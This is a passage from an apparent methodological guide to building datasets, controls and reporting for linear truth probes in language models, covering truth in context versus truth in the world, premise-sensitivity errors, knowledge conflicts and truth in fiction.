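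Both stories name all four cities and none of the countries, so all the sentences share about the same number of words with their stories. If the first story had contained the words "Paris is the capital of Italy", a probe could have scored well by detecting repetition. Each story also states the facts it leaves unchanged, because readers can disagree about whether something a story doesn't mention is true in it. Half the stories in the full dataset should put the unchanged pair first, so that a fact's position in the story doesn't predict whether its sentences are opposed.

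Each prompt gets a label for world truth and another for truth in context. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) points out that an answer that follows a false context is acceptable in that context but factually wrong. Jayabahu recorded four labels for each trial of the ally and rival game: the secret bit, the answer the game prescribed, the letter that encoded that answer, and the answer the model gave.

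### Irrelevant text and no text

Text in front of a sentence can move its score whatever the text is about. To measure this, put the four sentences after a passage of similar length and rhythm that has nothing to do with capitals:

> The bakery on the corner had been empty for thirty years, and the florist's for ten. The old sign was green, and the new one blue.

If "Paris is the capital of Italy" scores higher after the Paris–Rome story than with no text, but rises just as much after the bakery passage, the invented capital did not cause the rise. *How Context Shapes Truth* extends this control by using contexts with different degrees of randomness. The version with no text shows whether the probe works on these sentences at all. Each of the four sentences now has four contexts, making 16 prompts, or 32 with the negations.

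Any instruction must be the same in all versions. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?". For simple facts about cities, probes fitted on the two kinds of prompt had almost perpendicular directions. The prompts also ended in different tokens, a full stop and a colon, but a control with matching endings gave consistent results in the layers where truth directions emerge.

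### Checking answers and answer words

Using the context label assumes that the model has followed the story. Asking the model which city is the Italian capital in the story and which is the capital in reality tests this. Asking in separate runs keeps the questions out of the text the probe reads. The item passes if the model answers Paris for the story and Rome for reality. Open questions are better than yes/no questions here, because a model that always answers "yes" is right half the time on balanced items. Some of Jayabahu's models had this problem, giving every rival the same answer, and Jayabahu recommends reporting success rates separately for each value of the true label. The report should also include the number of rejected items, since the results apply only to facts the model knows and stories it can follow.

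Some experiments read the activation just before the model answers, when it also carries information about the next word. If true statements always lead to "Yes", a probe can tell them from false ones by detecting only the upcoming "Yes". Asking "Is that wrong?" on half the prompts removes this correlation. Jayabahu's random letter codes do the same, and the correlation between the letter and the prescribed answer stayed between −0.05 and −0.01. In the final layer of the Mistral model, one probe decoded the letter with an AUROC of 0.975 and another decoded the secret bit with an AUROC of 1.000.

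### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

Researchers usually test a probe by assigning 70% of the prompts at random to training and the rest to testing. With crossed items, this leaks world labels from the training set to the test set. "Paris is the capital of France" occurs in four prompts, so when one of them is in the test set, the chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set is $1 - 0.3^3$, or about 97%. The sentence's world truth is the same in all four, so a probe that has memorised the sentence gets the world label right. Memorising it doesn't help with truth in context, which varies across the four prompts. A random split therefore overstates how well a probe detects world truth.

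Splitting by sentence is not enough either. If "Paris is the capital of France" is in the training set and "Paris is the capital of Italy" is in the test set, the probe learns to associate "Paris" with "true", which misleads it in testing. The two items that share stories should stay together as one block, entirely in training or entirely in testing. A stricter test also holds out the wording. Jayabahu's random splits allowed the same prompt configuration on both sides. In a separate test, Jayabahu fitted a probe to predict the bit that the model has to work out, using two of the four templates. On the other two, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onwards.

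Choosing a probe's layer by its score on the test items can make noise look like a result. Suppose a probe is at chance on opposed items at all 32 layers, and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.04. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 32 AUROCs would average about 0.58. Errors at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the inflation would be smaller in practice. Real differences between layers can be much larger. Some of Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes ranked rival trials perfectly at one layer and backwards at a later one, so a researcher who picked the layer after seeing the opposed items could report either result.

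The remedy is a third group of blocks, used only to choose the layer. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) does this with a model trained on the board game Othello, using 60% of the games for fitting, 20% for choosing the layer and 20% for a single final test. The selection blocks must contain opposed and negated items, because the probe that reversed on negated sentences was nearly perfect on affirmative ones at the same layers. A plot of the scores at every layer shows how much the choice of layer mattered.

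### Baselines

A text-only classifier shows how well the wording predicts the label without the model. On a crossed dataset, a classifier that sees only the final sentence must score 50% on truth in context, because every sentence occurs equally often with both labels. Any other score means that the items are unbalanced. On world truth, it should score near 50% for new blocks. A second classifier should also see the story, since simple overlap between story and sentence may predict the context label. When there is no obvious single baseline, Garg recommends reporting several, each with more information than the last.

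Garg trained text-only classifiers on the datasets from *The Geometry of Truth*, giving them only counts of short runs of words and letters. They were right 46% of the time on statements about cities but 99% and 97% on the two sets of number comparisons, so a high probe score on those two sets shows little about the model. Transfer between datasets was more informative. A text-only classifier trained on the number comparisons classified 49% of the Spanish–English translations correctly, while the published probes got 97%. The probes therefore achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the possible improvement over the classifier.

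A classifier that sees only the text can also score below chance. Garg trained one on affirmative statements about cities and tested it on their negations, which repeat every city–country pair with the label reversed. The classifier scored 35% because it had memorised the pairs. The published probe for LLaMA-2-70B scored 37% on the same transfer, so the probe's score alone is weak evidence of a reversal inside the model.

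The embedding layer, which holds each token's vector before any processing, is another baseline. The final full stop has the same vector in every prompt, so a probe there is at chance. Averaging the vectors over the sentence gives a more useful baseline, which captures the words but nothing about the story. Garg also discusses conditional probing, a 2021 method that fits one probe on the embeddings and another on the embeddings plus a deeper activation. The deeper layer's contribution is the second probe's improvement over the first.

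Control tasks test how much a probe can learn by memorising. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech. For the control, they gave every distinct word a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising the assignments. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points.

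For a truth probe, the equivalent is to label each sentence by coin flip and keep that label in every context. If the split keeps blocks whole, the test sentences are new, so the control should score 50% and a higher score is a sign of leakage. *Refit the Probe* (2026) used ten different shuffles, which is safer than one. Shuffling can also be restricted to preserve a cue whose effect the researcher wants to measure. A probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) could score well by inferring a state's position in the text, so the researchers shuffled the real labels only among states at the same position. In a crossed dataset, one would shuffle labels only among sentences that follow the same story.

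*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to selectivity because the best model for its control task is a pure memoriser, which makes the control unlike a real language task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) adds a control with random directions for difference-of-means probes applied to data they were not fitted on, because these probes have little opportunity to memorise that data. None of these controls can replace opposed items. A probe that learns to read truth in context from aligned training data can have high selectivity, because the activations do encode that property, even though it is the wrong one.

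### Reporting the results

If 80% of the items are aligned, a probe that only follows the story can get every opposed item wrong and still have an overall accuracy of 80%. A report should therefore give the average score and the number of items for each of the four cells, with separate AUROCs for the aligned and opposed items. Readers can then calculate $a$, $b$ and $g$.

The intervals should treat the block as the unit, because prompts built from the same facts tend to succeed or fail together. With 50 blocks of 32 prompts, if the scores within a block have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error of an average score is $\sqrt{1 + 31 \times 0.2}$, or about 2.7, times what it would be if all 1,600 prompts were independent. A bootstrap accounts for this by drawing 50 blocks at random with replacement, recomputing the result, repeating this 1,000 times and reporting the range of the middle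 95%. Garg also resamples related test items together, such as all the works of one creator.

The bootstrap fails when a score is perfect, because every resample is perfect too and the interval has zero width. A probe that fails on 6% of blocks would still make no errors on 50 blocks about one time in twenty. Jayabahu also cautions that an AUROC of 1.000 does not mean certainty about new examples. Jayabahu could not give intervals for the main results because the records lacked the exact test counts for each role. Saving every item's score, block and cell preserves those counts.

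## Truth given stated premises and supplied documents

The Paris story specifies Italy's capital, so "Paris is the capital of Italy" is true in it. Most prompts are less complete. A prompt might contain the premise "December is during the winter for New York", followed by the statement "In New York, days are shortest in December". The premise supports the statement but doesn't prove it. Here, truth in context means truth conditional on what the prompt asserts, which can support a statement, contradict it or leave it open. The same applies to a supplied document, such as a news article that the model has to summarise.

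### A hypothesis with and without its premise

In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, the researchers score a hypothesis with a probe and then score it again after adding a premise. Their prompts call each sentence "correct" or "incorrect", so changing one word denies a sentence and leaves its wording alone. Ordinary negation is less clean, since "the four children are not swimming" still presupposes four children. The probe reads the full stop after the verdict on the hypothesis. Each hypothesis $h$ appears in five settings:

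- with no premise, which gives the probability $p(h)$;
- after an affirmed premise, $p(h;q^+)$;
- after the same premise denied, $p(h;q^-)$;
- after a corrupted premise, in which random characters replace the letters of every word, $p(h;\tilde q)$;
- after an unrelated premise, $p(h;q')$.

Each of these probabilities combines two prompts, one that calls the hypothesis correct ($h^+$) and one that calls it incorrect ($h^-$):

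$$p(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\,p(h^+) + 1 - p(h^-)\,\big].$$

If adding text raises both terms on the right by the same amount, the changes cancel. A shift that affects all sentences alike, such as the one chat formatting causes, therefore mostly cancels.

The hypotheses come from two datasets. EntailmentBank pairs school science questions with facts that support the right answer. These facts entail the claim that the right answer is correct and contradict the claim that a wrong answer is correct. SNLI consists of sentences about pictures, where a premise such as "Four children are playing in some water" entails "The children are wet". The model is not shown the pictures, so it has no prior knowledge for judging the hypothesis. However, earlier research had shown that a classifier can predict many SNLI labels from the hypothesis alone, because of patterns in how people wrote the sentences.

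Neither dataset contains opposed items like the Paris example. An EntailmentBank prompt with affirmed premises is an aligned item, because the premises are true and the answer they support is also true in reality. Denying the premises removes a reason for the answer without giving a reason for the opposite one. For example, if December were not in New York's winter, December days might still be the shortest there. In SNLI the model has no access to world truth, so only truth in context can vary. The researchers therefore ask whether a probe's scores change coherently when the premise changes.

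### The premise effect and four error scores

The premise effect is the change in probability that an affirmed premise causes:

$$PE = p(h;q^+) - p(h).$$

Its average size, ignoring the sign, is the probe's premise sensitivity. A value near zero would mean that the probe reads a prior belief, one that does not depend on the text in front of the hypothesis. The researchers express four kinds of error in multiples of the premise effect, which makes them comparable between probes that react strongly to context and probes that react weakly:

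$$E_1 = \frac{|p(h;\tilde q)-p(h)|}{|PE|}, \qquad E_2 = \frac{|p(h;q')-p(h)|}{|PE|},$$

$$E_3 = \max\left\{\frac{p(h;q^-)-p(h)}{PE},\, 0\right\}, \qquad E_4 = \frac{|p(h;q^-)-p(h;q^+)|}{|PE|}.$$

Suppose a probe gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 with no premise, 0.8 after the affirmed premise, 0.6 after the denied premise, 0.7 after gibberish and 0.35 after an unrelated sentence. The premise effect is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Gibberish shifts the probability by 0.2, so $E_1$ is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. The unrelated sentence shifts it by 0.15, so $E_2$ is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5. An ideal probe would score 0 on both, since neither gibberish nor an unrelated sentence bears on the hypothesis.

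$E_3$ and $E_4$ correspond to the two ways of treating a premise described earlier. Suppose a model gives the premise a probability of 0.9, and gives the hypothesis 0.8 if the premise is true and 0.3 if it is false. A model that accepts the prompt's assertions gives the hypothesis 0.8 when the prompt affirms the premise and 0.3 when the prompt denies it. The researchers call this a conditional belief. A model that relies on its own estimate of the premise gives the hypothesis 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 in both cases, which is a marginal belief. By the rules of probability, a fully coherent model would also give the hypothesis 0.75 with no premise, as its prior belief. The marginal and prior beliefs can differ in practice only if mentioning a premise leads the model to use knowledge that it would otherwise have ignored.

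$E_3$ penalises a probe for departing from the conditional belief, and $E_4$ for departing from the marginal one. Both depend on a single ratio, the effect of denying the premise divided by the effect of affirming it:

$$r = \frac{p(h;q^-)-p(h)}{PE}, \qquad E_3=\max\{r,0\}, \qquad E_4=|r-1|.$$

| Effect of denying the premise | $r$ | $E_3$ | $E_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as affirming it, and larger | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
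| Same as affirming it | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half as large as affirming it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal and opposite | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The sum is never below 1, so no probe can do well on both scores. A sum above 1 can have two causes. The premise may support the hypothesis more when the prompt denies the premise, which makes no sense on either reading. Or denying the premise may count against the hypothesis, which is reasonable for a model that takes the prompt at face value. Telling these causes apart requires looking at each score separately.

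### What the Llama-2 and OLMo probes did

The researchers fitted each probe twice, once on hypotheses alone and once on hypotheses that followed affirmed premises. The table gives results for Llama-2 7B, using the layer with the highest accuracy for each probe. Accuracy is measured on hypotheses that follow affirmed premises. The two gap columns give the average probability of entailed hypotheses minus that of contradicted ones. The "model's output" rows use the model's own probabilities for the words "correct" and "incorrect" instead of a probe.

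| Data | Probe and training data | Accuracy | Gap, premise affirmed | Gap, premise denied | $E_1$ | $E_2$ | $E_3$ | $E_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntailmentBank | Model's output | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 1.11 |
| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression, hypotheses alone | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 1.36 |
| EntailmentBank | Difference of means, hypotheses alone | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
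| EntailmentBank | Logistic regression, with premises | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.08 | 1.16 |
| EntailmentBank | Difference of means, with premises | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 1.26 |
| SNLI | Model's output | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| SNLI | Logistic regression, hypotheses alone | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.13 |
| SNLI | Difference of means, hypotheses alone | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.54 |
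| SNLI | Logistic regression, with premises | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SNLI | Difference of means, with premises | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.35 |

An $E_1$ near one means that a string of random characters moves the probability about as far as the real premise does, and an $E_2$ near one means the same for an unrelated sentence. The logistic regression probe fitted on EntailmentBank hypotheses alone has an $E_1$ of 1.04 but is still 93% accurate. This is possible because $E_1$ measures how far the probability moves, regardless of direction. Real premises mostly move it in the right direction, while random characters can move it either way.

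Some of the effect of the unrelated premises in EntailmentBank may be justified, because they are distractors that the dataset's builders had ranked as potentially relevant before annotators left them out. This reason doesn't apply to gibberish. Fitting the probes on hypotheses with premises lowers most of the $E_1$ and $E_2$ scores to between 0.45 and 0.6, but this is partly because such probes react more strongly to real premises, which increases the denominator.

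The gap columns show how much the EntailmentBank probes depend on the prompt. Denying the premises doesn't change which answers are true in the world, so a probe for world truth should still separate right answers from wrong ones. But the gap falls from 0.70 to 0.03 for the difference-of-means probe fitted with premises, and from 0.82 to 0.20 for logistic regression. These probes largely follow the premises stated in the prompt, even for school science that may have appeared many times in the model's training data. This is consistent with their low $E_3$ scores, and even the probes fitted without premises behave similarly.

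On SNLI, by contrast, the probes fitted with premises still favour the entailed hypotheses by 0.55 or more after a denied premise, and the gap grows for the probes fitted on hypotheses alone. The model has no way to know what is in the picture, so it is unlikely to be relying on its own estimate of the premise, which is how the definitions above interpret a low $E_4$. More likely, mentioning children and water raises the score of "The children are wet" whether or not the prompt calls the description correct. The patterns in SNLI's wording probably also add to the gap, since they are present whatever the premise. A low $E_4$ can therefore come from poor handling of denial, and testing on premises whose truth the model cannot estimate can reveal this.

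*Truth-value judgment in language models* also looked for a layer at which a probe is accurate but ignores premises, as would be expected if the model stored its prior beliefs separately. It found none in Llama-2 7B, and the larger Llama-2 13B was not consistently more coherent. The paper also compared $E_3$ with $E_4$ layer by layer in the open model OLMo-7B, before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests). In the later layers, the tuned version leans more towards $E_4$ errors, so its probe scores depend more on whether the prompt affirms or denies the premise. The researchers suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true. One pair of models is weak evidence for a general claim, but this is a plausible side effect of training a model to accept what users tell it.

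The errors could come from the probes or from the model, so the researchers used several fitting methods to reduce the risk of blaming the model for a flaw in one method. One new method, which needs no labels, searches for a direction along which the activations of a statement and its negation are mirror images. On EntailmentBank, its probe was 63% accurate when fitted on hypotheses alone and 87% accurate when fitted with premises. The researchers conclude that current truth probes do not justify attributing beliefs to these models, since a set of beliefs should not change in response to random letters.

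### Moving the premise along the truth direction

A probe's score for a hypothesis could follow the premise even if the truth direction plays no part in how the model uses the premise. To test whether it does play a part, the researchers edited the activations of Llama-2 13B. At layers 8 to 14, they moved each affirmed premise towards "false" along the direction that a probe had found in hypotheses with premises. They edited only the activations at the word "correct" or "incorrect" and the full stop after it. They then read the probability of the hypothesis along the same direction.

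The probability of entailed hypotheses fell, by about ten percentage points at most, and that of contradicted hypotheses rose. So a premise's position along the truth direction partly determines the position of a later sentence that depends on it. The directions from the difference of means and the new label-free method had larger effects than the one from logistic regression. All the edits were the same size, so the effect does not come merely from disturbing the activations by that amount. The researchers count its smaller effect against logistic regression, along with its incoherent scores on SNLI. But when they fitted the probes on EntailmentBank with premises, logistic regression was at least as coherent as the difference of means.

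The edit explains why the output of a probe trained only on isolated facts will change in response to a story. The model seems to use the same direction to represent a premise as true and to infer what follows from it. If the premises of a false story are represented as true along that direction, statements that follow from the story will shift along it too.

### Passages that support the right answer

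A supplied document usually contains many statements, and the model has to find the relevant one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* tested whether probes fitted on simple facts, such as "The salmon is a fish", work on answers that depend on a passage. The researchers fitted logistic regression, a linear support vector machine, the difference of means and a small neural network to activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B. They then applied the probes to three tasks without refitting them:

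- SciQ: 1,000 science questions with a supporting passage, each paired with the right answer and with a randomly chosen wrong one.
- BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage, with some answers flipped to balance true and false.
- XSum: 998 one-sentence summaries of news articles, half of them faithful and half containing invented material.

The researchers report that the probes transferred to both question answering and summarisation. Accuracy improved for most probes when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples. The linear support vector machine gave the best-calibrated probabilities by average squared error, one of the study's two calibration measures.

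The researchers describe this as a test of contextual truth, as distinct from factual truth, and the XSum result supports this. The summaries report details such as the scores in a golf tournament, which the model is unlikely to know, so it has to check them against the article. However, a probe could also score well on XSum by detecting which collection a summary came from, because the faithful summaries come from the original dataset and the others come from a separate collection that annotators had marked for hallucinations.

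SciQ and BoolQ can't separate truth in context from truth in reality, because their passages support answers that are also true in reality. For example, one SciQ question asks what we call compounds, such as oxygen, that can accept electrons, and the passage supports the correct answer, "oxidants". Such aligned items fix only the sum of the two weights in the score decomposition. Changing the passage to consistently call these compounds "antioxidants", one of the question's wrong options, would make that answer true in context and false in reality. The rest of the prompt, including the list of options, could stay the same.

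The same paper includes a related experiment with false text in the prompt. The researchers took 50 questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, and put five worked examples before each question. In one version all five examples had right answers, and in the other the last three had wrong answers. The probes performed nearly the same on both, which shows that a few nearby falsehoods do not much affect how a probe classifies the final answer. But a wrong answer to one exam question implies nothing about the next, so a false example does not settle whether the final answer is true in context, whereas denying a premise in EntailmentBank directly removes support for the answer. The two results are therefore compatible, and a false example is not a substitute for a passage that contradicts the fact being tested.

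### How a passage turns and lengthens the truth vector

Instead of asking whether a fixed probe still works, *How Context Shapes Truth* measures how far the direction itself changes when the prompt contains a passage. The researchers ran four instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. For each statement they wrote four prompts, which instruct the model to support or refute the statement, with or without a passage. They recorded the activation at the end of the prompt and used the statement's real truth value to sort the two instructed answers into a true one and a false one. The truth vector for statement $k$ is the difference,

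$$v_k = a_{k,\text{true}} - a_{k,\text{false}},$$

computed once with the passage ($v_{k,c}$) and once without it ($v_{k,nc}$). The angle between the two vectors measures how far the passage has turned the direction. The ratio

$$\frac{\lVert v_{k,c}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{k,nc}\rVert^2}$$

measures how far it has stretched the gap between the two answers. The researchers average both over all the statements in a dataset.

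In all four models, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers, as unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would be. The angle then fell sharply, starting around layer 9 in Llama and Mistral and reaching its minimum near layer 15. In Qwen and SmolLM, the fall started at layers 14 to 16 and the minimum came between layers 20 and 25. After that, the angle levelled off or rose again, depending on the dataset, and never reached zero. A probe fitted on statements without passages should therefore transfer best at the middle layers, though not perfectly.

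The effect on length was smaller and less regular. For Llama, the average ratio at the final layer ranged from 1.01 on political fact-checks to 1.34, and it was significantly above 1 on seven of the eight datasets. It ranged from 0.85 to 1.18 for Mistral, from 0.98 to 1.13 for Qwen, and from 0.95 to 1.26 for SmolLM. If the ratio compares squared lengths, as the formula is written, a ratio of 1.34 means a vector only about 16% longer, since the square root of 1.34 is 1.16.

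#### What the angle can't show

A wrong label doesn't change the angle or the ratio, because the researchers use the same real-world label with and without the passage. Suppose that the vectors for one statement are (2, 0) without the passage and (2, 1) with it. The angle is about 27° and the ratio is 5/4. Swapping the labels of the two answers changes the vectors to (−2, 0) and (−2, −1), which have the same angle and ratio. Labelling the passage prompts by what the passage supports would make a difference only when the passage contradicts the world. It would then reverse only one of the vectors, and the angle would change from 27° to 153°. The angle therefore depends on whether the labels follow truth in the world or truth in context, which has to be decided before measuring it.

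Each vector also reflects the instructed answer, not only whether that answer is true, because it is the difference between activations from two prompts that tell the model to give opposite answers. Averaging the vectors over equal numbers of true and false statements before measuring the angle would cancel most of the instructed-answer part, because "support" is the true answer for half of the statements and the false one for the rest. The researchers instead measure the angle for each statement and then average the angles, which leaves that part in. Their steering experiment does use averaged vectors. Adding such a vector to the activations flipped the model's answer in nearly every case for Mistral, SmolLM and Llama, but for Qwen the rate fell as low as 11% on one dataset. The averaged directions therefore affect what most of the models write, but this result again does not show which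 kind of truth they represent.

#### Relevant and irrelevant passages

To test whether a passage's content matters, the researchers replaced it with five kinds of irrelevant text: random characters, random words, grammatical nonsense, Wikipedia paragraphs, and passages belonging to other statements in the same dataset. In Llama and Mistral, a relevant passage usually turned the vector further than an irrelevant one. In the two smaller models, a relevant passage often turned the vector no further but usually lengthened it more. The researchers suggest that smaller models have fewer dimensions for keeping different contexts apart, so they vary the vector's length instead.

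There were exceptions in both directions. On legal texts about corporate lobbying, random characters turned Llama's vector 10° further than the relevant company descriptions did. The legal texts were among the least readable in the study, and the researchers think the models may have failed to extract anything useful from them.

### Passages that contradict what the model learned

In a knowledge conflict, a passage contradicts the model's training data. Among cases with supplied documents, this is the closest to the Paris story. *How Context Shapes Truth* uses the ConflictQA dataset, which contains 1,244 passages that agree with what a model had answered from memory and 1,244 that contradict it. The next table gives the angle caused by the passage minus the angle caused by an irrelevant text, in degrees, at the final layer.

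| Model | Contradicting passage vs random characters | Contradicting passage vs another statement's passage | Agreeing passage vs random characters | Agreeing passage vs another statement's passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.4 | 13.0 | 2.0 | −10.3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 15.0 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.0 | −0.8 | −4.1 | −9.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 2.3 | 2.0 | −3.1 | −1.8 |

In the two larger models, contradicting passages rotate the truth vector much more than irrelevant ones do, while agreeing passages rotate it no more than irrelevant ones, and sometimes less. This pattern is much weaker in the small models, and for SmolLM only one of the five comparisons survives a strict correction for the number of tests. In Llama, contradicting passages rotate the vector more than agreeing ones, but agreeing passages lengthen it more, with a final-layer length ratio of 1.34 compared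 with 1.20. In SmolLM, contradicting passages both rotate and lengthen the vector more than agreeing ones do.

The angle for contradicting passages also kept rising in the later layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The researchers connect this with a 2024 finding by Jin and colleagues that some attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) retrieve what the model has memorised, others copy from the context, and the two kinds compete in later layers. If so, the conflict is still unresolved late in the network, and whether a probe picks up the memorised information or the context may depend on the layer it reads.

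Two problems weaken these comparisons. The ConflictQA passages contradict GPT-4's memory, but the researchers note that their smaller models may never have learned the facts, in which case the passages would not contradict those models' memory. The analysis also keeps only statements for which the model followed all four prompts. Llama followed 51% of the instructions with a contradicting passage and 41% with an agreeing one, and the other three models also followed fewer when the passage agreed. Presumably a model is least likely to write an answer that conflicts with both its memory and the passage. If so, the filter discards the statements for which the model has the strongest memory, which are the ones a knowledge-conflict experiment most needs.

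The researchers propose monitoring the angle in systems that retrieve documents before answering, where an unusually large angle in later layers could reveal a conflict. This needs a baseline because, as the legal texts show, a passage that the model can't use may also produce a large angle. The angle also correlated only weakly with changes in the model's output probabilities.

#### Probes for conflict and for source

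A more direct approach, which Zhao and colleagues took in 2024, is to fit a probe for a signal in the activations that the context and the model's memory disagree. In the score decomposition, this probe measures the agreement term, so it gives "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Italy" the same score after the Paris story. It can detect the conflict, but it can't identify which of the two sentences is true in reality.

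A knowledge-source probe is meant to detect whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. The usual way to get labels is to write counterfactual prompts. The passage makes Paris the capital of Italy, the prompt asks for the Italian capital, and the model's answer reveals the source. "Paris" must have come from the passage and "Rome" from memory. The objection is that every item of this kind contains a conflict, so "the answer came from the passage" and "the passage won the conflict" are the same label. Four kinds of item would separate them:

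| Source of the answer | Passage conflicts with memory | No conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Passage | The passage makes Paris the Italian capital, and the model answers "Paris" | The passage gives the timetable of an invented ferry, and the model repeats a time from it |
| Memory | The same passage, and the model answers "Rome" | The passage is about a bakery, and the model answers "Rome" |

Counterfactual datasets fill only the middle column. They leave out the most important cell, the one with the ferry, where the passage supplies the answer and the model has no remembered answer to override. ConflictQA adds passages that agree with the model's memory, but these don't fill this cell either. If the passage gives Rome as the capital and the model answers "Rome", the answer could have come from the passage or from memory, so the item has no source label.

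The size of the problem depends on how much of the probe's score comes from source and how much from the outcome of the conflict. Suppose a source probe has an AUROC of 0.92 on conflict items, which corresponds to a gap of 2 under the normal noise assumed earlier. If the whole gap comes from source, the probe should also have an AUROC of 0.92 when it ranks ferry items against bakery items. If half comes from source and half from the outcome, the gap falls to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76. If the whole gap comes from the outcome, the AUROC would be 0.5, because the no-conflict items have no outcome.

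In the no-conflict items, a probe might separate the ferry prompt from the bakery prompt by detecting whether the passage is relevant to the question. Putting both the ferry and the bakery in every passage, and changing only the question, keeps the passage the same. But the subjects of the questions still differ, since Rome is familiar to the model and the ferry is not. A probe that detects familiarity would pass this version of the test, so a high AUROC would not rule out that explanation. A score near 0.5 would be strong evidence that the original probe had learned the outcome of conflicts.

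How much this matters depends on the probe's purpose. A probe meant to predict whether a model will follow a forged document needs only the middle column, because every item of interest is a conflict. Tracing ordinary answers to their sources requires the right column, since most retrieved documents report things that the model either learned in training or that did not come up there.

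## Truth in stories and in conversations that depart from reality

A retrieved document is supposed to describe reality, so if it contradicts what a model learned in training, one of the two is wrong. "Paris is the capital of Italy" can be true in a novel without anyone being mistaken, because fiction doesn't have to match reality. But a story states only a few facts, so anyone who labels statements as true or false in it has to decide what is true about everything it leaves out.

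### What is true in a story

The easiest statements to label are those the story makes outright. *Truth in Fiction, Impossible Worlds, and Belief Revision* (Badura and Berto, 2018) adopts the default rule that whatever a reliable narrator states is true in the story. The rule doesn't cover what the story leaves unstated. When Heathcliff and Catherine meet for the last time in *Wuthering Heights*, the text doesn't describe his clothes, yet readers assume he is dressed as a country gentleman, not a circus clown.

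The philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to fill such gaps. Lewis (1978), in *Truth in fiction*, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. Take all the worlds in which someone tells the story as known fact. A statement is true in the story if it is true in those of these worlds that differ least from ours. Let $F_A$ be the worlds where someone tells the story as known fact and statement $A$ is true, let $F_{\neg A}$ be those where someone tells it as known fact and $A$ is false, and let $d(w)$ measure how much a world $w$ differs from ours. Then $A$ is true in the story if

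$$\text{some } w \in F_A \text{ has } d(w) < d(v) \text{ for every } v \in F_{\neg A}.$$

Philosophers call this Analysis 1. A simpler version, Analysis 0, ignores distance and requires $A$ to be true in every world where someone tells the story as known fact. García-Carpintero's *Truth in Fiction Reprised* gives an example of a truth that Analysis 0 leaves out. In the Sherlock Holmes stories, Holmes has two nostrils, but in some worlds where Watson tells the story as known fact, he has three. Analysis 1 discards those worlds because they differ from ours more than they need to.

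The rule gives $A$ a context label of +1 if $A$ is true in the story and −1 if the negation of $A$ is true in the story. If neither is true, $A$ has no label and the designer should drop it.

**A real city in a novel.** García-Carpintero notes that in the Holmes stories it takes longer to walk from 221b Baker Street to Waterloo than to Paddington. Conan Doyle need not say so, because London's streets are the real ones in the nearest worlds. In the same way, the Seine flows through Paris in the story where Paris is the capital of Italy. "Paris is in France" is harder to label. Italy might govern from a foreign city, or the border might have moved, and neither world is clearly closer to ours. "Paris is in France" should therefore not be in the dataset, even though the story seems relevant to it.

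*Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) discusses a narrator who lies. In a song, a stockman called Ugly Dave makes wilder and wilder boasts until he claims to be the duke of everything. Lewis says that in the fiction a stockman is telling a pack of lies, so it is not true there that Dave is the duke of everything. The singer is pretending to be a man who is himself pretending. Lewis admits that he can't say what distinguishes this from simply pretending to be a duke, so the labeller has to rely on a reader's judgement.

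Lying characters are still useful to a dataset designer. Suppose a story reads, "The ambassador lied in every letter, and on Monday he wrote that Paris was the capital of Italy." Nothing else in the story changes the capital, so Paris is still the capital of France there. "Paris is the capital of Italy" is false in this story and true in the original one, although both texts contain the claim. A probe that responds only to whether a claim appears in the text would score the sentence high after both.

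Badura and Berto point out that *The Lord of the Rings* does not settle whether Frodo has an even or an odd number of hairs on his feet. No world with an even number is closer to ours than every world with an odd number, so neither the even nor the odd statement is true in the story. The two statements are negations of each other, so labelling both as false would be a mistake.

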